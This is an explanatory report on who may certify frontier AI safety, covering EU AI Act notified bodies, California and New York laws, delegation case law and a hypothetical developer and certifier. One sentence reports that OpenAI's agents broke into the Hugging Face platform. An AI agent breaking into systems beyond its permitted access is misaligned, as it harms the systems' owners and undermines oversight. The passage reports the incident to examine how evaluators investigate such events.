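# How authority to certify AI safety is granted and withdrawn

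## What it means to have authority to certify AI safety

A body with authority to certify AI safety can declare that an AI system, or a company's safety work, meets stated requirements, and others must or will act on that declaration. Aviation and financial audit have had comparable authorities for generations. For the most capable AI systems, people still disagree about who should hold this authority. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* described proposals for independent audits of particular uses, a market of private certifiers, a single testing entity, government approval before release, and outside assessors who work inside AI companies.

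Suppose Fenwick is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law sets its own threshold). It has finished a model and wants to release it next month, but its country's law forbids release without a certificate. Fenwick asks Bexley, a firm of forty assessors, to examine the model and approve it. Bexley is the certifier, the person or body that assesses a system or its developer and issues the sign-off. A sign-off is a formal decision that the system, or a stage of work on it, may proceed.

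Whether Bexley's approval of Fenwick's model should count depends on whether Bexley is authorised, able and free to decide, and whether others will accept its decision. If the government has authorised Bexley to certify only medical software, its view of the model has no legal effect, however well founded. To be able to decide, Bexley needs someone who knows how to test whether the model would help an amateur make a pathogen, and who has enough access to the model to do so. Bexley may not be free to decide if Fenwick pays two-thirds of its fees, because a refusal could close the firm. A hospital that buys the model, an insurer, a foreign regulator or a court may act on the certificate without repeating the assessment. Anyone who does so is called a relying party, and can later stop accepting the certificate.

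A yes to one of these questions is not evidence of a yes to another. A university laboratory may have the best testers in the country and no client to please but lack the power to delay a release, while a ministry may have that power but no staff who can interpret the results. The question of freedom also has two parts. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard, defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. Even if Fenwick owned no share of Bexley and gave it no orders, Bexley's partners might still badly want the model to pass.

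### The chain from legislature to developer

In a typical certification system, a legislature decides which products need approval and empowers a public authority to run the system. The authority chooses certifiers, often on the advice of an accreditation body, which checks certifiers. The certifier, not the legislature or the authority, examines the developer's product and issues a certificate, and the developer may then sell the product. Five terms describe what these parties do to one another, and newspapers often use them interchangeably.

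Designation is a public authority's decision to give a certifier a legal role. PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, still uses the older ISO/IEC wording, "governmental authorization of a conformity assessment body to perform specified assessment activities". A conformity assessment body is an organization such as a certifier or testing laboratory. Designation answers the first question by giving Bexley the authority to decide.

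Accreditation is a finding by a recognised accreditation body that a certifier is competent for a stated kind of work. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the finding also covers impartiality and consistent operation, so accreditation is relevant to whether Bexley is able and free to decide. It does not by itself give Bexley any legal role. The accreditation body's own authority can come from government, but ISO/IEC also allow it to come from contracts, the owners of a certification scheme, or market acceptance.

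Certification, the step that Fenwick cares about, is the certifier's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The certifier must be a third party. If Fenwick states that its own model meets the requirements, the standard's term for this is a declaration. Work by an outside consultant who acts for Fenwick and under its control also counts as Fenwick's own.

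Registration means entry on an official list. The law may require it before a firm can practise, but it need not involve any test of competence, so Bexley could be registered just by filling in a form. Delegation means giving a power to another person or body, within limits, while remaining answerable for its use. If the ministry let Bexley's staff sign the ministry's own release permits, the minister would still be answerable for a permit that led to disaster.

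The EU's AI Act sets up such a chain. According to the European Commission's *Article 28*, an entry in its online guide to the Act, each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which assesses, designates and monitors certifiers. The state may leave the assessing and monitoring to its national accreditation body. Within the authority, the officials who decide on a certifier must be different people from those who assessed it, and the authority may not offer certifiers' services or sell consultancy. Once the authority has designated a certifier and notified it to the Commission and the other member states, the certifier is a notified body. Under this year's amendment to the Act (Council of the European Union, 2026), a notified body may assess only the categories and types of AI system in its designation, which officials record with a list of codes. A body with a code only for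 biometric systems, for example, may not assess an AI component in a medical device. Fenwick's model would not enter this chain merely by being powerful, because the European Commission's *Article 3* defines "conformity assessment" in terms of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems.

Older industries divide the work in similar ways. NIST, the US standards agency, designates accredited American certifiers to telecom regulators for specific activities. The regulator or another responsible party then formally recognizes them, so three parties must each make a decision before a certifier's work counts. New Zealand has a similar arrangement in its trade agreements. IANZ's *Designated conformity assessment body* explains that the government appoints a designating authority, which then designates certifiers that have demonstrated their competence.

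A government could assess AI safety itself instead of authorizing others to do it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue against relying mainly on this approach for frontier AI. They write that most governments struggle to hire and keep people with the skills, and that a predominantly private system keeps power over AI oversight from concentrating in one institution. They also oppose leaving the job to private firms alone, and would have governments set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent work. The argument about skills seems to me the weaker of the two if it is meant to hold permanently, since a well-funded public laboratory could hire the same people, but the argument about concentrated power would still apply.

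### When a sign-off binds

Most of the documents that Bexley's work on the model will produce cannot prevent Fenwick from releasing it, even if their findings are alarming. A test result, for example, might record that the model gave usable instructions for a dangerous procedure in three of 200 attempts. In an expert opinion, a virologist might write that three is too many. An audit report would compare evidence about Fenwick's safety work with requirements set in advance, and might find that Fenwick skipped a review its own policy requires. AI researchers have their own terms for parts of this work. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring or analysing properties of a system or the organisation that runs it, "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, and "assessment" for either or both.

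In the ISO/IEC sequence, a decision follows the findings. Somebody reviews them, concludes whether the requirements have been met, and only then issues a statement. That statement does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. A sign-off is binding when a rule outside the document, either a law or the company's own policy, forbids the activity from going ahead without it. Bexley therefore holds a binding sign-off if such a rule prevents Fenwick from going ahead after Bexley refuses.

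A legal duty to commission an assessment can also achieve little if its scope is too narrow. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology judges that the law's scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

An evaluator without a binding sign-off can still matter a great deal, as METR, a research organisation that tests what frontier models can do on their own, shows. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, for which companies gave it some non-public access and computing credits. At that time METR had no formal arrangement with any of them and no commitment to future access. Later, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted more direct access to non-public information,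 and more editorial independence for the evaluators, than in earlier outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count its review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Yet METR, whose list of evaluations runs to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, still says that one purpose of that work is to pilot third-party evaluator arrangements.

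Such work does change what companies release. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems in tests before release, which developers then fixed. But they also found that, as of December 2025, developers took part voluntarily and evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. An evaluator in that position relies on the readers of its report to put pressure on the developer. A board may become alarmed, a large customer may leave, or a minister may use her own powers. Most of that pressure disappears if the developer can keep the report confidential, and a developer that disliked the last report can choose not to invite another.

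### Office, person and organisation

It also matters whether the authority belongs to a person, a firm or an office, because people resign and firms change hands. Suppose a country's law gives the final signature to the office of chief inspector at the ministry. When the inspector retires, her successor takes over the authority and the open files, and the permits she signed remain valid. This provides continuity, but the successor has the power whether or not he understands the subject, and whoever appoints inspectors can get a different decision by appointing a different inspector.

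Authority can instead attach to a named person. For example, Bexley's lead assessor might be the only person there who may sign for frontier models, because she has passed an examination. Everyone then knows whom to blame, and she cannot leave the signing to a junior colleague. But if Fenwick hires her away, her authority does not pass to her replacement, and Bexley has to stop certifying frontier models until somebody else qualifies.

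If the designation names Bexley itself, the authority belongs to the organisation, and staff can come and go without interrupting the work. But the three people who understood frontier models could all leave, and outsiders might not notice because the certificates would look the same. The amended AI Act partly addresses this by requiring notified bodies to update the documents behind their application whenever relevant changes occur, so that the authority responsible for them can check that they still qualify. This depends on the bodies being candid about who has left. Designers can combine the three forms. For example, an organisation could hold the designation, only named employees could sign for it, and the holder of a public office could overrule them.

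### Losing authority and losing a certificate

If Fenwick's model later fails the requirements, Bexley can withdraw Fenwick's certificate. ISO/IEC define suspension and withdrawal as acts of the body that issued the statement. Suspension restricts the statement temporarily, and withdrawal revokes it. Withdrawing Fenwick's certificate does not affect Bexley's other clients, and Bexley can still issue certificates.

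If Bexley's assessors are incompetent or under Fenwick's influence, the public authority acts against Bexley. It can restrict the firm's authority to fewer kinds of system, suspend it for a time, or withdraw it altogether ("revocation" means the same as withdrawal). A US federal rule that FindLaw reproduces separates this job from control of the products. A designating authority designates, monitors, suspends and withdraws certifiers, while a separately defined regulatory authority controls the sale and use of what they certify. After a withdrawal, Fenwick may still hold a certificate from a firm that can no longer issue one, although nobody has found anything wrong with the model. The AI Act uses "withdrawal of an AI system" differently, to mean preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market.

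### Why AI strains the chain

Certification works best when the product stays as the certifier left it, the tests are settled, and there are enough people to run them. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions well. Developers keep changing their systems after approval. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they found that companies often updated systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess them. Under the AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the first assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose, but someone still has to notice that an update qualifies. The tests are also unsettled. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, called model evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science" in its early years, and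 at the end of 2025 Brundage and colleagues still found benchmarks with doubtful validity and standards that were only beginning to form. Few assessors have the skills, and most of those at work had no more access than an ordinary user. The Council of the European Union gives late standards and the late establishment of national authorities as reasons for postponing the Act's main high-risk duties, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

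## Where the power to certify comes from and how far it binds

Whether Bexley's refusal binds Fenwick depends on what rule forbids release without Bexley's approval, who made it, and who can enforce it. If a hospital's contract with Fenwick requires a certificate, the two parties made the rule, and the hospital can enforce it by refusing to pay. If a statute requires one, a legislature made the rule, and a regulator or attorney general usually enforces it. Sometimes the rule is only a promise that no court will enforce, such as September's voluntary White House Accord.

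How far a sign-off binds Fenwick depends on what happens if it releases the model without one. There may be no consequences, or the refusal may be used as evidence in a lawsuit two years later. Fenwick may also be fined, or an official may order it to take the model down. Even a fine may not deter Fenwick, which could choose to pay it and release the model anyway. If Fenwick has revenue of €20 billion a year, a 3% fine would cost it €600 million, while a $1 million penalty would cost it about half an hour's revenue.

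The table applies this test to the main AI laws as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | What it requires, and from when | If the developer goes ahead without a favourable outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 43: biometric systems | A notified body's assessment, unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards and chooses to assess itself; from 2 December 2027 | Where the Act requires the notified body, the sale is unlawful. Fines reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and authorities can order withdrawal |
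| Article 43: the other listed high-risk uses | The provider's own assessment; from 2 December 2027 | Nothing, because the Act requires no outside assessment. Skipping the internal one is unlawful |
| Article 43: AI in products under existing EU safety laws | Whatever assessment the product's own law prescribes, in some cases by a notified body; from 2 August 2028 | The sale is unlawful if the product's law requires a notified body |
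| AI Act: general-purpose models | No certificate before release; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The release is lawful, but the Commission can later demand changes or withdrawal and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mandatory audits | Skipping the audit is a breach. A bad result blocks release only if a rule also requires the developer to pass |
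| California SB 813 | Nothing of developers; the state must set up a voluntary scheme by 1 January 2028, which the governor has largely brought forward to 1 May 2027 | Nothing under SB 813, though an audit is relevant in a lawsuit |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of anyone who offers or conducts certain AI audits; from 1 January 2029 | Nothing for the developer. An unregistered auditor breaks the law |
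| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework, incident reports and a state oversight office; from 1 January 2027 | Nothing for lack of a certificate. Breaches of the Act's own duties can cost $1 million, or $3 million if repeated |

### The European veto and its limits

The AI Act gives private certifiers, called notified bodies, a veto over a small group of products. Suppose Fenwick builds a system that identifies faces in the crowd at a stadium. Article 43 lets Fenwick assess the system itself if it has fully applied either harmonised standards or common specifications. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission adopts common specifications when those standards are missing. If neither exists, or Fenwick has applied them only in part, it must go to a notified body. Late standards therefore give notified bodies more power, because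 more companies need their approval when the bodies have the least settled text to apply.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, takes the notified body's place. The EU's legislators kept a public certifier for some of the most sensitive uses. The market surveillance authority can also allow a high-risk system into use for a limited time during the assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life.

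For the other uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system and signs the declaration itself. A buyer who hears that a hiring tool is "high-risk and compliant" may wrongly assume that an outsider has examined it. The Commission can extend the notified bodies' role to these uses, but until it does, Bexley's refusal to approve a hiring tool would have no effect under Article 43.

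A general-purpose model such as Fenwick's new one needs no certificate, but the Commission can act after release. It can demand documents and evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. If it finds a serious problem, it can require Fenwick to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Bexley could be one of those experts, but the Commission would make the decision.

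### What American states have bound themselves to

California has two laws about AI auditors, and neither requires Fenwick to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. SB 813, whose text the legislative tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to draw up criteria and then use them to designate independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The statute expressly allows developers to release a model without engaging an IVO or undergoing an audit. It also states that nothing in the scheme amounts to a state endorsement of any AI system. The law gives the state no right to insist on an assessment, although Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, announced it as a sign that California was taking the lead in assessing AI's safety risks.

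SB 813 offers developers some help in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law-firm summary on Mondaq calls the meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause refers to the performance of an audit but doesn't mention its result, so Fenwick could cite Bexley's audit even after failing it. This would be a dangerous defence, because the injured person's lawyer could use the same report to show that Fenwick knew about the problem and went ahead.

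AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. A covered audit assesses controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a purely scientific test of a model's abilities may fall outside the definition. If Bexley works unregistered, the agency can refer it to the attorney general, but Fenwick's release stays lawful. Newsom's order of 18 September sped up both laws. Mondaq gives the registry's new opening deadline as 1 May 2027 in one place and 1 December 2027 in another.

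A failed assessment could still have legal force in California if Fenwick has promised to abide by it. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires a large frontier developer to publish and implement a safety framework. If Fenwick commits in its framework not to release a model that an outside assessor has failed, releasing one after Bexley's refusal could break the law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Fenwick can avoid that risk by leaving the commitment out of its framework.

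California has repeatedly considered compulsory audits without adopting them. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement in response to opposition, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. An earlier version of SB 813 was more elaborate than the final law. A new commission would have published minimum standards based on legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

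Illinois's SB 315 makes audits mandatory, a step California had avoided. A duty to undergo an audit is weaker than a duty to pass one. Fenwick has to let at least one outsider in, and the audit produces a document that Fenwick may later have to explain. But Fenwick satisfies the mandate even if Bexley's report is damning, and someone needs a separate legal power to stop the release.

Under New York's RAISE Act, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees large developers' safety frameworks and disclosures but does not issue release permits. A state testing centre could give such an office its own measurements, which would help it challenge a developer's account. The measurements would not bind Fenwick either, unless the legislature attached a consequence to them.

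### California's proposal for mandatory certification

Newsom's September order also asked for ideas that went further than the laws he had just signed. It asked experts to consider independent audits and a shutoff for dangerous models, though it did not require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The Government Operations Agency responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford.

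The main change is that assessment would become compulsory. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes baseline standards that the state would set for all AI companies, with independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The scope may be narrower, since UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an account by the Anadolu news agency, reports that the baseline requirements would apply to major developers of advanced models.

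IVOs would need a licence. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California's government, reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise, and would also consider assigning evaluations to IVOs itself. According to UA.News, licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Under SB 813, by contrast, an IVO's yearly report covers its own methods, governance and funding, and need not mention that Fenwick's model failed.

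The proposal would give state officials, not the IVOs, the power to shut a model down. They could use it when they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once. Fenwick could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it, but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

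Other recommendations would give the state more information. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. A surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

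The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Supporters describe this power differently. In Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, praises the proposals for including a ban. But a campaign page, AI Special Session's *Newsom*, quotes the agency as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners want lawmakers to impose one now because they expect the danger to become clear only when it is too late to act.

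All of this concerns catastrophic risk. Existing state law, as CalMatters summarises it, defines that as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. The definition does not include discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health. Some of the proposal's co-authors argue that having credentialed auditors would later make those harms easier to assess too. The auditors' procedures and record-keeping could plausibly help with this, but their expertise is less likely to, since somebody who can judge what information a model can provide about pathogens may know little about hiring bias.

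The recommendations bind nobody until the legislature acts, and it had not done so by the start of December. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that on 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. At the same event he said of a special session, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner." Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026), which printed the remark, found that no legislative leader had publicly committed to a special session.

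By 1 December the plan had changed. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that, according to Newsom, four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for the bills. McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker a bill on the pace of AI development. With a new legislature due to take office on 7 December, the decision on a special session seemed likely to fall to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification and shutdown authority. Agencies can write forms and hire staff under an executive order, but Fenwick will not need an IVO's approval unless a bill passes.

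### One failed assessment under four regimes

Suppose that in February 2027 Bexley tests whether Fenwick's new model will help with a dangerous biological procedure. Bexley's limit is usable answers in 1% of attempts. The model gives usable answers in 3 of 200 attempts, or 1.5%, so Bexley refuses to certify it. Fenwick releases the model a week later.

The European Union does not require certificates for general-purpose models, so the release breaks no certification rule. If the model is powerful enough for the Act to treat it as a systemic risk, Fenwick must assess and reduce that risk, and Bexley's result is evidence that Fenwick has not done so. The model stays on sale until the Commission acts. The Commission can open its own evaluation and, if it agrees with Bexley, require Fenwick to restrict or withdraw the model. If Fenwick defies the Commission, it faces the €600 million fine.

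In New York, Fenwick has to follow its published safety framework and report serious incidents. Bexley's refusal is neither an incident nor a breach of the framework unless the framework gives outside assessors a say. The state's oversight office might ask hard questions, but it issues no permit that it could withhold.

California's present law leaves Fenwick almost as free. Even as a designated IVO, Bexley has no duty under SB 813 to report the result to the state. SB 53 requires Fenwick to publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them, so the public may read Fenwick's account of the test. The refusal is most likely to matter if someone is hurt and sues.

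If the legislature enacted the November proposals, Bexley would send the state its full findings. Officials could order a shutdown if they saw compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, but three answers in 200 might not persuade a judge of that, in which case the ordinary standards would apply. Fenwick would have broken the law by going ahead if the new statute made a favourable IVO finding a condition of release, but not if it required only that Fenwick undergo the assessment. The bill's drafters will have to choose between these rules, and the first would give a private firm the power to stop a product.

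### How far the law lets a private firm hold a veto

American and European courts limit how much public power a government can give to private parties. The leading American case is Carter v. Carter Coal (1936). Congress had let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal and a majority of the miners set maximum hours for the entire industry, and a similar rule covered wages. The Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave the power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses they regulated. In 1940, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins, the Court upheld a new scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

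The Court returned to the subject in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecom companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private nonprofit company runs the fund and prepares the financial estimates used to set the charge. The challengers argued that the company was effectively setting a tax. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the company only advised the FCC, which made the decisions. The Court found the FCC's supervision sufficient even though, under the commission's rules, the proposed charge takes effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days.

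Bexley resembles that nonprofit company if it tests Fenwick's model against standards a public agency has adopted, and the agency can reverse Bexley's refusal. It looks more like the coal producers if it writes its own standards and nobody can overrule it, especially if Fenwick's rivals own it or pay most of its fees. The 2025 case, however, concerned a charge on a whole industry. Bexley would be deciding about one company's product, so a court might demand a fuller hearing for that company.

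Those rulings concern federal laws, and a California statute would face somewhat different tests. The Supreme Court has also applied the US Constitution's guarantee of due process to local laws that give private parties a veto. In Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge (1928), a Seattle ordinance allowed a home for elderly poor people only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property agreed. The Court rejected that condition because the neighbours could refuse out of selfishness or whim and no official could review their decision. California courts ask whether the legislature settled the basic policy itself and provided safeguards against abuse. A statute that required IVOs to certify "safe" models without defining what risk was too high would be easy to challenge under that test.

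European law on delegation starts from Meroni v High Authority (1958). The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had let bodies set up under Belgian private law run a scrap-metal scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment, and the Court of Justice ruled in its favour. The Court held that an institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it could supervise their use against objective criteria, but could not delegate wide discretion, because the private body's choices would then replace those of the responsible institution.

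The court relaxed its approach in the short-selling judgment of 2014. Britain had objected to a regulation that let ESMA, the EU's securities markets agency, ban short selling (bets that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The court upheld the power because the legislature had specified when ESMA could act and whom it had to consult, the bans were temporary, and courts could review them. But ESMA is a public agency created by EU legislation, so the judgment gives only limited support for a private firm holding similar powers.

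A notified body that checks whether a system logs its operations, as the AI Act requires, has little discretion. The Act also requires providers to reduce the remaining risk to a level they judge acceptable, and a notified body that disputes this judgement comes closer to making policy. EU law eases the problem by requiring an appeals procedure for notified bodies' decisions and keeping those bodies under public supervision. Meroni also applies imperfectly, because member states designate notified bodies under powers granted by the legislature, while the High Authority was delegating one of its own tasks. The ruling would apply more directly if the Commission let an outside firm decide which general-purpose models could stay on the market.

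A government on either side of the Atlantic could therefore probably make Bexley's refusal binding. It would be wise to publish the standard first, require Bexley to give written reasons, and let an official reverse the decision quickly. California's proposal reserves the power to shut down a model for state officials, so that power raises none of these questions about private delegation. Fenwick could still challenge a shutdown order as unfair or unfounded.

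### State laboratories, licensed firms or no veto yet

A government can avoid the delegation problem by testing models itself. A public laboratory has no clients to lose, and voters who dislike its decisions know which government to blame. Brundage and colleagues' doubts about public hiring and concentrated power still apply, however, and political ambition is another problem. CalMatters describes Newsom as widely expected to run for president. A governor in that position might gain from a dramatic shutdown, and another might want to keep a large employer happy.

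Licensing private certifiers would spread the work among several organisations. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, later one of California's four experts, proposed this in 2019 as "regulatory markets". A government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy the services of one. Competition gives the regulators a reason to find better and cheaper methods, but also a reason to be lenient if developers choose their own regulator. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

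Private certifiers can also depend on developers for the resources they need. METR investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits (paid access to a model). OpenAI provided the credits for free, and the model was from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A state laboratory would have the same expense, but a legislature could fund it.

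On this evidence, it is better for licensed firms to do most of the testing and for a public authority to make any decision that stops a release. This arrangement uses scarce private expertise and has a firmer legal basis, but it depends on the authority employing enough specialists to repeat some of the tests. An agency that cannot interpret Bexley's results will approve whatever Bexley recommends. The Consumers' Research judgment suggests that courts may tolerate such deference, but Bexley would in effect be making the decision.

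Some people would give neither kind of certifier a veto yet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains this view through an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while delay may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime, because developers design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. It does not treat the law as final, and calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic and welcomed the November proposals on the company's behalf, saying that they moved the conversation on independent evaluation forward.

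Bexley's result illustrates the case for waiting. If the true rate of usable answers were exactly 1%, which meets the limit, 200 attempts would still produce three or more about a third of the time. A binding refusal could therefore keep an acceptable model off the market for months. Bexley could fix this by making several thousand attempts. It would be much harder to establish that 1% is the right limit, or that answers which look usable in a test would help an amateur in a real laboratory.

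This is a good argument against requiring developers to pass tests when it is unclear what the results mean. It is a much weaker argument against requiring assessment, because compulsory assessments would supply the missing evidence that is the reason for waiting. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in 2024, the first yearly audits would have been due in 2026. The argument also does not rule out an emergency power, which responds to signs of imminent danger and does not require officials to certify in advance that a model is safe. A legislature could begin by requiring assessment and full disclosure to the state. It could then require developers to pass the tests for each hazard once different laboratories could test the same model for that hazard and reach the same answer.

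## How a certifier's competence is checked before it is approved

In the EU, a member state's officials check an applicant against a list of legal requirements, and the other member states can object to the result. California will ask would-be IVOs to describe and justify their own methods. To join the state's separate registry, AI auditors will have to provide little more than contact details, a short description of their services and an outline of their procedures.

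### The European application

Suppose a company called Bexley wants to assess systems that identify faces in a crowd. If it is based outside the EU, it will normally have to set up a subsidiary there first, because Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be a legal entity under a member state's law. It then applies to that state's notifying authority under Article 29, describing the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. If the national accreditation body has certified that Bexley meets the requirements of Article 31, it attaches the certificate. Otherwise, it must supply enough documents for the authority to verify this itself.

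Article 31 requires Bexley to have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, so a professor who helps for two weeks a year would not be enough. These staff must have experience of the relevant types of AI system and of data and computing, and know the Act's requirements. Bexley's procedures must take account of a client's size and sector and the complexity of its system. Bexley also needs suitable cybersecurity, and liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability. Its staff and subcontractors must keep what they learn confidential, since a file on Fenwick's system would be valuable to a rival. The article also covers conflicts of interest.

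The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements, so the notifying authority has to decide how many assessors are enough and what they should be able to find in a flawed system. The authority therefore needs specialists too, and Article 28, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires it to have enough competent staff, with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law. All member states' authorities must also develop their procedures together, which should make it harder for Bexley to look for the country with the easiest examination.

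Bexley may fill some gaps by subcontracting. If it has no laboratory for measuring how often a system confuses two faces, it can hire one under Article 33. It must make sure the laboratory meets the requirements of Article 31, inform the notifying authority and get the client's agreement. Bexley remains fully responsible for the work, and must keep its records on the laboratory's qualifications for five years after the contract ends. Article 31 also requires Bexley to have enough expertise of its own to judge what outsiders do for it, so a firm that can only pass on a laboratory's report should fail the examination.

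If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states under Article 30. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it rests on other documents. Bexley may start work if nobody objects. Otherwise, the Commission consults the state and Bexley and decides whether the authorisation is justified. In two weeks, the other states can read the file but cannot repeat the examination, so they mostly rely on the accreditation body.

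The table follows Bexley along both routes. The objection periods and the date in the last row come from the Act, and the other durations are assumptions.

| Step | With an accreditation certificate | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Bexley applies | 11 January 2027, to the accreditation body | 11 January 2027, to the notifying authority |
| Examination of its competence ends | 13 September 2027 | 15 November 2027, because the authority has to recruit AI specialists first |
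| Authority reviews the certificate and application | 20 September to 1 November 2027 | No separate step |
| Authority notifies the Commission and other states | 1 November 2027 | 15 November 2027 |
| Objection period ends | 15 November 2027 | 15 January 2028 |
| Position on 2 December 2027, when the duties for biometric systems begin | Bexley can issue certificates | Bexley must wait about six more weeks |

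Accreditation saves time here mainly because the authority is short of examiners. If the authority had also finished by 13 September and sent its notification that day, Bexley could have started without a certificate on 13 November, two days earlier than with one. Neither date is ideal for Fenwick. On the accredited route, Bexley would have only 17 days to assess a new system before the duties begin.

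### Short cuts for existing certifiers

Many certifiers already hold a designation under another EU product law, such as the one on medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets them use the documents supporting that designation to speed up their AI application. Where the product law provides for it, they can submit one application and go through one assessment for both laws. The European Union says this avoids duplication without reducing scrutiny.

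A further concession, which is harder to defend, lets these certifiers assess AI in the products they already handle, as long as their existing notification included an assessment of the independence and competence that Article 31 requires. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The problem is that the earlier assessment may not have covered AI. If a certifier qualified in 2022 because its engineers understood infusion pumps, its file may contain very little evidence of whether they can judge a machine-learning system that sets the dose. Unless an official checks this specifically, the certifier could begin assessing AI on the basis of an examination of other skills.

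The European Union's explanatory recitals describe this temporary power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties for AI in products begin in August 2028. The operative article sets a deadline for applying but does not specify what a certifier may do while it waits for an answer.

Weak examinations of certifiers would also affect the Commission. Its AI Office is responsible for any compulsory outside assessment of certain high-risk systems, including many that developers build on their own general-purpose models. The amended Act requires the Commission to entrust those assessments to notified bodies, so it will depend on national authorities to choose competent ones.

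### What accreditors examine

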